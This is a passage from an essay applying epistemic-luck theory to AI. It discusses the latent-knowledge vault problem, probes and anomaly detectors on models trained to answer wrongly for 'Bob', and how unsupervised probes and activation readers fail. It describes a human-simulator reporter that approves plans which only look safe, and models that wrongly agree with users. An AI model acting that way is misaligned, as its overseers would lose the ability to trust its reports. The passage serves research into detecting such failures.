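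The method also cannot detect luck that doesn't show up inside the model. Smith's reasoning about Jones's Ford was ordinary, and nothing in his head reflected that Brown really was in Barcelona. The vault case suits the method better because the predictor represents the theft, but if the thief deceived the predictor too, there would be no anomaly to find.

### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

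*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's internal state can reveal the truth when its output is false. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 models. Each answered correctly if the prompt contained "Alice" and made systematic errors if it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the Bob answer accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, as in 12 + 13 = 35. On questions about inference between sentences, the Bob answer was "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contained a word like "not", a pattern that is one of the annotation artefacts in MNLI.

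The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations for Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. The best type of probe separated true from false with an average AUC of 0.79. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%. The models therefore still represented much of the truth while giving Bob's wrong answers.

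A probe trained on Alice's questions could have learned to predict either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to output, since the two agree for Alice. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer. In later layers they sometimes followed the output, so a probe from the wrong layer would have reproduced Bob's mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues also tested a simple form of anomaly detection. They fitted detectors only to Alice's easy questions, then used them to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The best detectors averaged an AUC of 0.95. They did worse on datasets where the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice, which suggests that they were not just responding to the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* later tested many more detectors on models of this kind and got good results on some tasks.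 Both the detectors and the ways of evaluating them probably need to improve before anyone relies on such methods where mistakes would be serious.

These experiments are easier than the vault in that people knew all the correct answers and the models had learned Bob's errors as an addition to Alice's correct answers. The results show that a translator can exist and that training can find it, but they don't show that training would find it in a model whose concepts are very different from ours.

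### Probes that find someone else's opinion

Since people cannot label the hardest questions, researchers have also tried to find a model's knowledge without labels. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It presents each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to assign them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

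[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 50% to both.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can get a perfect score without tracking truth. For any yes/no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. Which property a real probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

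Experiments on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, showed that this happens in practice. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, probes trained without labels learned to distinguish the two words, and their accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%. When the prompt instead mentioned a character called Alice and her opinion of the review, the probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

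In another experiment, the prompt showed that Alice disliked capitalism and always misclassified texts about companies, but it never gave her opinion of the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies.

The comparison with the human simulator is close but not certain because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe in the film-review experiment might only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer. They still expect the problem to affect more sophisticated methods. A language model needs to represent what different groups of people believe to predict what they write, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as knowledge.

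Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including training on easy questions with known answers. The methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. A remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In a test on political statements, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked which were factually correct.

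Prominence can also fail to help in a simpler way. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and a method that used no labels did no better than guessing. The task was deliberately impossible, because nothing told the model about this preference. The failures that worry Canavan and colleagues are harder to notice, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check the results against.

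### Putting a model's internal state into words

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They could recover the word both from the model's text and from its internal activity, but a single word is much easier to recover than a fact about the world that people have no concept for.

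In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method of describing a model's activations in text well enough that the activations can be reconstructed from it. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a passage from a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text. The descriptions therefore contained information that was in Qwen's activations but that Qwen could not reliably report when asked.

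This training does not reward a description for being what a person would believe, so it gives a human simulator no obvious advantage. But a description can help reconstruct the activations just by repeating the text, and descriptions often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims with a short final stage in which a language model rewarded statements it could verify and penalised those it could refute. This stage also brought back a judge whose mistakes a model could learn to copy.

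In another of their tests, which bears on sensitivity, Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether the answer changed. They then tested whether someone could tell from a description of the activations that the square had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the results much after an early stage. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, in which case reading them cannot replace changing the input.

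A system that reads a model's activations can also be unreliable in ways its users don't notice. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a description can pass a prediction test because it captures something merely correlated with what matters.

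Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, changed the training labels rather than the internal state. In each training example, they told the model how good its evaluator was. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and the reward for wrongly agreeing varied with how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the researchers tested the model with a description of a strict evaluator, which it had never trained with, it wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. However, the model learned to use the descriptions in only six of the nine training runs. The idea is promising for the vault, because a model that simulates an evaluator who cannot be deceived would give the same answers as a translator. But the model can easily tell what such an evaluator would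 say about one-digit addition.

### How the simulator's true answers can be lucky

Suppose nobody has tampered with the camera, the diamond will stay in the vault, and the human simulator answers "yes". This differs from reading a stopped clock, because the simulator would answer "no" if a thief were going to take the diamond in full view. The diamond's future position cannot cause the present answer, but the state of the vault and the planned actions cause both, as the woman's intention does in Goldman's example of the trip into town.

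The simulator also differs from BERT's overlap rule, which ignored who paid whom. Watching a video is a good way to find out whether a diamond is there, and the simulator concludes what a sensible viewer would. A guard who watches the screen in a normal building knows that the diamond is in its case. If a model's output can count as knowledge at all, the simulator's answer should probably count under the same conditions.

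Two changes to the story introduce luck. In the first, a thief puts a fake on the pedestal, but a guard stops the thief at the door and leaves the real diamond on the vault floor, out of the camera's view. The simulator answers "yes" because the camera shows the fake, and the answer happens to be true because the real diamond is still in the vault. This is intervening luck, as in the case of Roddy and the sheep.

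In the second case, the same system guards 100 vaults, and thieves have left perfect fakes in 90 of them. The simulator answers "yes" about one of the other ten. Nothing has gone wrong in this vault, but the same method would have been wrong about most of the others. This is environmental luck, and people who think Henry knows he sees a barn should also think the simulator knows the diamond is there. A successful anomaly detector would flag the vault with the diamond on the floor but not this one, because here the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

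Whether the simulator's answer is sensitive depends on how the diamond would most easily have gone missing. In a shop, the easiest way might be an open theft, which would change the answer to "no". In a vault that stops all ordinary thieves, perhaps only a theft that also deceives the camera could succeed, and the answer would still be "yes". Better locks can therefore make the diamond safer but the answer less sensitive.

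### The comparison with testimony

One may object that none of this distinguishes the simulator from an ordinary witness. Witnesses also report what they have concluded from what they saw, and they would be wrong if someone had deceived them. If the guard phones the owner and says that the diamond is on the screen, the owner learns that the diamond is there without first having to rule out a perfect fake.

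The simulator does not report what the predictor's internal state indicates, but this alone does not answer the objection. Viewers can learn the news from a newsreader who reads out a reliable script without believing it, because the script depends on the facts. In normal conditions the simulator's answers also depend on the facts, so an owner who has not seen the video can learn from the simulator that the diamond is there.

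The comparison fails when the owner has seen the video and wants a second opinion. Suppose that 1 in 100 videos of a diamond is misleading. After watching one, the owner can be 99% confident that the diamond is there. An independent witness who is right nine times out of ten, whatever the video shows, could raise this to 99.9% by agreeing. The simulator's "yes" may be correct, but it adds no evidence and leaves the owner's confidence at 99%, because the simulator would have answered "yes" to all 100 videos.

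### Who lacks knowledge

In normal conditions, the owner may well know that the diamond is in the vault, but mainly because the camera works. The owner also believes that the reporter has checked whether the camera can be trusted, which is false if the reporter is a simulator. Suppose the owner infers from this belief that nobody has secretly tampered with the camera. The conclusion may be true, and the reporter's perfect training score gave the owner a reason to believe it. But it rests on a false belief, and the reporter would have given the same answer after a successful deception. If the owner has no other grounds for trusting the camera, this is a Gettier case even when everything in the vault is in order.

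A simulator would also get a perfect score, so an evaluator can't infer from the score that the reporter is a direct translator. The evaluator who chose seed 101 by its MNLI score had a similar problem. Testing the reporter on cases like the fourth row of the table would provide better evidence, if the evaluator had another way to find the right answers.

The owner's position gets worse if the AI uses the reporter to choose its plans. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 plans, of which 10 keep the diamond safe, 40 only make it look safe, and 950 fail visibly. A direct translator would approve only the 10 good plans. A human simulator would also approve the 40 deceptive ones, so four out of five of its 50 approved plans would lose the diamond. If the AI picks one of these 50 plans at random and happens to get a good one, the owner's belief that the diamond will be safe is true but could very easily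 have been false, even though only 4% of the plans considered were deceptive.

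## Which conditions on knowledge sort the cases correctly

The owner of the vault, the doctor with the Covid detector and the evaluator with a contaminated benchmark can all be right by luck, but by different kinds of luck. The table takes one lucky success from each of the eight cases. Some rows use the invented variants because the experiments did not always isolate a single lucky answer.

| Lucky success | Where the luck enters | Kind of luck | Who lacks knowledge | What excludes it most directly |
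| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT accepts a valid inference because the words match | The process | Neither intervening nor environmental | The model, and a user who trusts it | Causal condition, sensitivity |
| A network diagnoses Covid from the lettering | The process | Neither intervening nor environmental | The network and the doctor | Causal condition, sensitivity |
| An evaluator picks the sound BERT run, seed 101, by its MNLI score | The training run for the model, the evaluation for the evaluator | Benign for the model, environmental for the evaluator | The evaluator only | Safety |
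| A classifier recognises a dog by faint patterns | The process, if the patterns come from the background | Neither kind, or no luck if they come from the dog | The classifier and its user, or nobody | Causal condition |
| An evaluator rightly believes that Qwen is better at mathematics, because of recalled answers | The evaluation | Intervening | The evaluator | Sensitivity |
| A model places Dallas in Oklahoma and still answers "Austin" | An intermediate step | Intervening | The model and its user | No false lemma |
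| A model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes | An intermediate step | Intervening | The model, and a user who accepts the explanation | No false lemma |
| A human simulator says "yes" about a real diamond when 90 of 100 vaults hold fakes | The surroundings | Environmental | The simulator and the owner | Safety |

Ernest Sosa's distinction between accurate and apt performances, which Chacón Sartori applies to language models, describes BERT and the Covid networks better than either textbook kind of luck. A performance is accurate if it hits the target, and apt if it does so because of the performer's competence. BERT's answer was accurate but not apt. Neither kind of luck fits these cases because no step in producing their answers failed, and their rules would leave out the relevant fact even in a setting where they always gave the right answer.

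Aptness is close to success through ability. That condition is missing from the last column, although it would exclude most of these successes. It is hard to use as a test because we have to settle what a model is able to do before we can say whether that ability explains the answer. It also fails to exclude the case in the last row if Pritchard is right that Henry succeeds through ability among the fake barns. Pritchard requires both ability and safety, and together they sort every row acceptably. The difficulty is deciding what the method was and which other situations were close enough to matter.

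### Luck without a false step

The no-false-lemma condition works well for the fraction case, where the model used an identifiable false step. BERT may contain no such step, in which case the condition has nothing to exclude.

In the blog post *Epistemic luck*, Wolfgang Schwarz proposes an account that does not need steps. People rely on background assumptions, for instance that things are as they look. In Schwarz's sense, a person relies on an assumption when their evidence supports a conclusion only if the assumption is true, even if they never think about it. In a Gettier case, the assumption is false, and given that fact the evidence would not support the conclusion, but the conclusion is true anyway.

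This condition sensibly implies that the doctor, who assumes that the network responds to the disease, does not know that the patient has Covid. The network actually responds to lettering, so its output is poor evidence of Covid. The condition also allows that Warfield's speaker with the 100 handouts knows there are enough. Even if the audience is not exactly 53 people, a fairly careful count of 53 makes it very likely that there are enough handouts.

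The weak point is the choice of assumption. Suppose the lettering at one hospital happens to match the disease every time. A doctor there would be wrong to assume that the network responds to the lungs, but right to assume that its output matches the disease. Whether the doctor is lucky depends on which assumption the doctor relies on, and the doctor may never have distinguished them.

### Truths that could not easily have been false

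Schwarz offers this account as a replacement for safety. A belief is automatically safe if its subject matter is modally robust, meaning that the relevant facts would be the same in all nearby possibilities. Suppose a nineteenth-century astronomer uses Newton's laws to work out that two asteroids will not collide. The conclusion is correct, but the laws give the wrong paths, and the real reason the asteroids will not collide involves general relativity. The astronomer's belief is justified and true, and it could not easily have been false, but Schwarz denies that it is knowledge.

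Such cases are not rare. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, discusses a colour-blind man who looks at a frog and believes that it is green. Every frog in the region is green for evolutionary reasons, and frogs of other colours could not easily have got there. His belief is safe, although he can't tell green from red. Similarly, if a vault's locks are so good that the diamond inside could not easily have gone missing, a program that always answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is there gives safe answers.

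Mathematics is the extreme case, because a true sum or theorem could not have been false. A model that has stored "12 × 13 = 156" therefore passes the simple safety test whether it learned the sum from a textbook or from a page of random digits.

### The same sum on four calculators

The broken calculator with the random display is the standard example of this problem. Three other devices that also show 156 for 12 × 13 are useful comparisons. One has a display stuck at 156, one looks up products in an accurate stored table, and one multiplies correctly.

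| Condition | Random display | Stuck at 156 | Stored table | Working calculator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple safety | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sensitivity, taken literally | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Safety across answers to the same question | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Safety across similar questions | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Sensitivity, tested by entering 12 × 14 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
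| Causal condition, tested by changing 13 to 14 inside the device | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Success through ability | Fails | Fails | Passes, as memory | Passes, as calculation |

Taken literally, sensitivity does no better than safety. It depends on what the device would show if 12 × 13 were not 156, which is impossible. On the usual logic of conditionals, any claim about what would happen in an impossible situation is trivially true, so every device counts as sensitive.

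One can instead change the question to 12 × 14, where the correct answer is 168. The stuck display still shows 156, so it fails the sensitivity condition. The random display almost certainly shows a different number and passes, because sensitivity requires only that the output change, not that it be correct. But the random display fails Nozick's further condition, that the person would believe the proposition if it were true, because a second attempt at 12 × 13 would probably produce another number.

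The causal condition for models does better. If changing 13 to 14 inside the device changes the output to 168, the answer depends on the right things. Of the single tests in the table, this one gives the best result apart from safety across similar questions, but it requires access to the device's workings and has the known limits of patching.

The ability condition also gives the right verdicts, and we can apply it without imagining a false sum. However, it leaves open which ability the stored table gives the network. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes a network that learns to add three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may then fail on four-digit ones, probably because it has memorised the sums. If we allow leading zeros, there are only 64 pairs to memorise. A network that has memorised them can reliably recall the answer to 101 + 011, but a user who concludes that it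 can add binary numbers in general is wrong.

### Which related questions count

In two rows of the table, the method is already judged across several possible beliefs, which philosophers call *globalized safety*. Hirvelä gives an independent reason for this approach, which is that whether someone was lucky depends partly on what would have happened instead. If a football team wins 2–0 but would have won by more in most nearby possibilities, the exact score was an accident, but the fans were not lucky to get a win.

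Philosophers disagree about which other beliefs to include:

- Pritchard includes every belief that the person could easily have formed on the same basis.
- Timothy Williamson includes beliefs in similar propositions, formed on similar bases.
- Hirvelä includes beliefs within the same subject of inquiry, formed by the same competent method.
- Ball (2016), in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, includes only answers to the same question.

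Ball's proposal rules out the random display, but not the stuck one if that display could not easily have stuck at another number. The broader proposals rule out both but risk excluding too much. *Against global method safety* (Bernecker 2020) gives the example of a woman who asks a customer in a football bar about a match, and he correctly tells her that it was a draw. The bar's customers are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores. He could easily have given her a wrong score, but she still seems to know that the match was a draw. An image classifier that is good at recognising dogs but bad at naming breeds raises the same problem.

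Defenders of safety can answer by describing the basis of the woman's belief more narrowly, as being told that the match was a draw. In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao therefore looks for a pair of cases for which no description of the basis gives the right verdict on both.

In one case, Roger asks his friend Novak, who works for the British intelligence service MI6, whether the agency secretly keeps human brains in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. Novak wrongly believes that it does, and lies to protect the secret by saying no. Roger's belief that it does not is true only because the lie cancels the mistake, but the belief is safe. It could not easily have been false, because the technology does not exist, and Novak, who is reliable about everything else, would have answered other questions correctly.

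In the other case, Stella is a creationist who teaches biology from reliable library sources. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, though her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Her pupils still learn the fact from her.

The obvious way to make Roger's belief unsafe is to count other false beliefs he could easily have formed, but this also denies knowledge to Stella's pupils. Roger could easily have formed the false belief that Novak believes what he says, and the pupils could just as easily have formed the same false belief about Stella. If such beliefs are not counted, the pupils keep their knowledge, but Roger's belief is no longer unsafe.

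The dilemma is a serious problem for safety as a complete account of luck. It is less serious for safety combined with a causal or ability condition, because Stella's statement comes from the evidence by way of the library, while Novak's comes from an error that he happened to reverse.

A model would be in Novak's position if two of its errors cancelled out on one question about Dallas and affected no other answer. A model is in Stella's position when it answers from a reliable encyclopedia entry even though its own stored information contradicts the entry.

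### Choosing the method and the range

The same choice decides the verdict in most of the eight cases:

| Correct output | Safe if we consider only | Unsafe if we also consider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT accepts "The actor paid the judge" | Questions in which nobody reverses the roles | The same question with payer and payee swapped |
| A network diagnoses Covid from lettering | Patients at a hospital where the lettering matches the disease | A healthy patient with the same lettering |
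| Seed 101 rejects a subject-object swap | The weights it has | The weights that other seeds would have produced |
| A classifier labels an unaltered panda correctly | A laboratory's own photographs | Pictures that attackers have altered |
| A model recalls the answer about 2²⁴ | The same question in other words | The question with a different exponent |
| A human simulator says the diamond is there | Ordinary days at the vault | Plans chosen because the simulator approved of them |

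Safety explains nothing if people may pick a column after seeing which verdict they prefer. But some choices are better than others, and one reasonable rule is to describe the method by what stays the same from one use to the next. Hirvelä imagines a feverish man who takes a thermometer at random from a box in which only that one works. His belief is safe if his method is "using this thermometer", but he picked the thermometer in order to form this belief and might pick a different one next time, so the rule excludes that description. The woman with the replacement lens looks through the same lens every day, so the description of her method can include it.

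The range of situations should also include some where the correct answer is different. If the correct answer never changes, a test cannot reveal that a display is stuck. Similarly, testing a Covid detector in a hospital where every patient has Covid cannot show whether it works.

Beyond that, the range depends on where the model is used. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Timo Freiesleben and Grote under which anyone who claims a model is robust must state what should stay stable and what may change. The relevant changes are those people can reasonably expect in that setting, and the acceptable loss of accuracy depends on how serious mistakes are there. A detector for a single clinic therefore has to withstand fewer changes than one sold worldwide.

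Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, adds that researchers should fix the target, the task and the changes before they see any results. People's interests then determine which claim is under test, but not whether it is true. If the claim fails, the researchers must narrow it for future tests or drop it, and they may not redescribe the method to save it.

No rule can list every relevant change in advance. Lopez-Paz follows Nozick's later view that people learn what to vary as they learn about the world. Physicists treated an object's length as the same for every observer until relativity showed that it depends on relative motion. Similarly, researchers had a better reason to swap the markers on X-rays once saliency maps had highlighted them.

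### Truth-tracking in language models

Several papers from 2026 apply ideas like these to language models. Reynolds assesses a whole arrangement, meaning the model together with its prompts, records, tools and human checkers. An arrangement has *corrective control* over a subject if it can detect and repair new errors about it. This requires that:

- information about the relevant facts reaches the arrangement;
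- the arrangement can detect a mismatch between the facts and its output;
- the check does not simply repeat the original error;
- the mismatch is specific enough to guide a correction;
- the correction happens in time and improves the output.

The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated instrument or from a model that generates it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the instrument's output depends on how much lead is in the sample. A model that recalls the `edit_only` option from Django's documentation is in between. Its answer benefits from corrections people made before it was trained, but if Django later renames the option, the answer will not change unless the model can look up the current documentation.

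The framework makes testable predictions. Access to documents should help a model mainly with medical questions that guidelines can answer, while a measuring tool should help mainly with questions about a particular patient's current state. If document access helped equally with both kinds of question, that would be evidence against the framework. So far, Reynolds has tried the analysis only on simulated data. The framework also predicts only where a system will tend to succeed, which doesn't show that a particular success was not lucky.

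Lopez-Paz starts from Nozick's proposal that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible changes. A small example shows what this means for a prediction rule. A quantity Y depends on X₁, and X₂ depends on Y:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance e²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ also has variance e², and e differs from place to place. The best estimate of Y from X₁ alone is always X₁. The best estimate from X₂ alone is X₂ multiplied by e²/(e² + ½), which is about 0.67 where e = 1 and 0.95 where e = 3. Lopez-Paz's principle favours X₁, because its relation to Y is the same everywhere.

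This would be too strict as a condition on knowledge. X₂ behaves like an instrument that measures Y with the same random error everywhere. The best correction to its reading differs from place to place because Y varies more in some places than in others. A nurse can still learn from such an instrument that a patient has a high fever.

Lopez-Paz sketches a test for language models but reports no experiments. The model lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that might change its answer to a question, answers the question under each one, and keeps what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, it declines to answer. Unlike a majority vote over repeated answers to the same question, this test changes the context each time. It could expose an answer that depends on the wording of the question, but not an error that runs through all the training data. Lopez-Paz acknowledges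 this limit and suggests consulting other models, documents or experiments.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets out conditions under which a model's honest answers are also true. The model must be able to guess the fact correctly from its information, and its picture of cause and effect must be accurate enough to use that information. The paper also defines a stricter requirement, *knowability*, under which every wrong answer must have zero probability given the observations. In the vault case, where a perfect fake is possible, the video alone does not make the diamond's presence knowable, though the predictor's other information might.

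*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) proposes that AI agents keep observation, computation and text generation strictly separate, so that a generated sentence could never count as an observation that supports itself. The paper concludes that this separation systematically excludes the conditions for Gettier cases. It should exclude that kind of circular support, but it doesn't rule out misleading observations, such as a camera image of a fake diamond. If the real diamond is on the floor, out of view, the agent's conclusion that a diamond is present is true by intervening luck, even though the agent has kept every role separate.

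### Lucky discoveries in science

Perhaps none of this matters much, if good inquiry depends on lucky successes anyway. Norton (2026), in *Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress*, argues that the history of science is full of them and that scientists celebrate them. His seven examples include these:

- John Dalton introduced modern atomic theory to chemistry with rules that also told him water was one atom of hydrogen joined to one of oxygen.
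- Sadi Carnot found the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while believing that heat is a substance that engines pass on without using up.
- Niels Bohr explained the stable energy levels of atoms with an inconsistent mixture of older ideas, most of whose other results turned out to be false.
- Edwin Hubble found that the speed of a galaxy's recession is proportional to its distance, but his constant was about seven times too large because he had misidentified a type of star.

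Norton judges a method by its actual record rather than by nearby possible worlds, which he thinks a clever philosopher can arrange to suit any conclusion. If the method produced many results that later science rejected, nobody had good reason to expect it to produce the correct one. In his view, it makes no difference to science whether Dalton's belief met a philosopher's definition of knowledge. Dalton made the discovery, and later chemists gave it a better foundation.

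Some of these successes may not be Gettier cases. James Bradley, another of the seven, explained in 1729 why the Earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of stars. He used a rule for adding velocities that relativity later replaced. For a star at right angles to the Earth's motion, the relativistic formula differs from Bradley's by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). The Earth moves at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the two results differ by about five parts in a billion. Bradley's false rule was close enough to the truth to support his conclusion, like the speaker's count of 53.

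Dalton and Carnot are harder to excuse, but Norton grants that none of the seven scientists succeeded by pure chance, because each method was partly right, though they could not yet tell which part. This makes them different from the man with the stopped clock.

The broader reply is that discovery and reliance have different standards. A chemist could use Dalton's atomic theory and spend decades correcting his formulas, but a patient can't wait for later research to show which of a detector's diagnoses were right. A lucky result can be useful in AI research too. The 2025 claim that random rewards can improve a model's mathematics was worth testing, even if the original evidence for it came from recalled answers.

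Judging a model by its track record instead of by possible worlds also requires choosing a range of cases. BERT had a good record on MNLI and a terrible one on HANS, and someone has to decide which record is relevant to the answer at hand.

### Whether reliability is enough

Another challenge is that users need only a model that is usually right where they use it. Vandenburgh describes this view as appealing because reliability can be measured, while nobody fully understands how a large network reaches its outputs. On this view, a saliency map that highlights a patient's shoulders would matter only if it predicted mistakes in practice.

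The best-developed theory of this kind is *computational reliabilism*, which Duran (2023) presents in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* as a way to justify reliance on machine learning. Grote and colleagues explain that, on this theory, a user can be justified in trusting a model without understanding its inner workings if certain safeguards are in place, including formal checks, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use and expert judgement.

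The diagnosis of Gettier luck is compatible with that theory, because a Gettier case already grants that the belief is justified. But it does conflict with the further claim that nothing beyond reliability matters. Vandenburgh challenges that claim with the example of a person who tells the truth 90% of the time and deliberately makes things up the other 10%. This person is fairly reliable, but it would be a mistake simply to believe whatever they say. The claim also faces a moral objection, since people may reasonably resent a decision about their lives that depends on an irrelevant feature, even if such decisions are usually correct.

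A similar problem can arise even if defenders reject 90% as too low and require a higher figure. Suppose a detector that relies on lettering is right about 99% of a hospital's own patients and always wrong about those transferred from elsewhere, who make up 4% of the total. Its overall accuracy is 0.96 × 99%, or about 95%. A doctor who accepts the detector's results because of that figure will be wrong about every transferred patient.

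A careful reliabilist would rightly measure the two groups separately. But the hospital has to suspect that transfers matter before it can do this, and the best reason to suspect it is evidence that the network responds to lettering. So knowing where a model is reliable requires either some idea of what its answers depend on or a test on every kind of patient it will meet.

Where such testing is possible and conditions hardly change, reliability may be all a user needs. A hospital that uses the detector only to estimate how many beds it will need next week can correct for a known error rate, but a doctor cannot use that rate to correct the result for one patient when deciding whether to stop looking for another cause of the symptoms.
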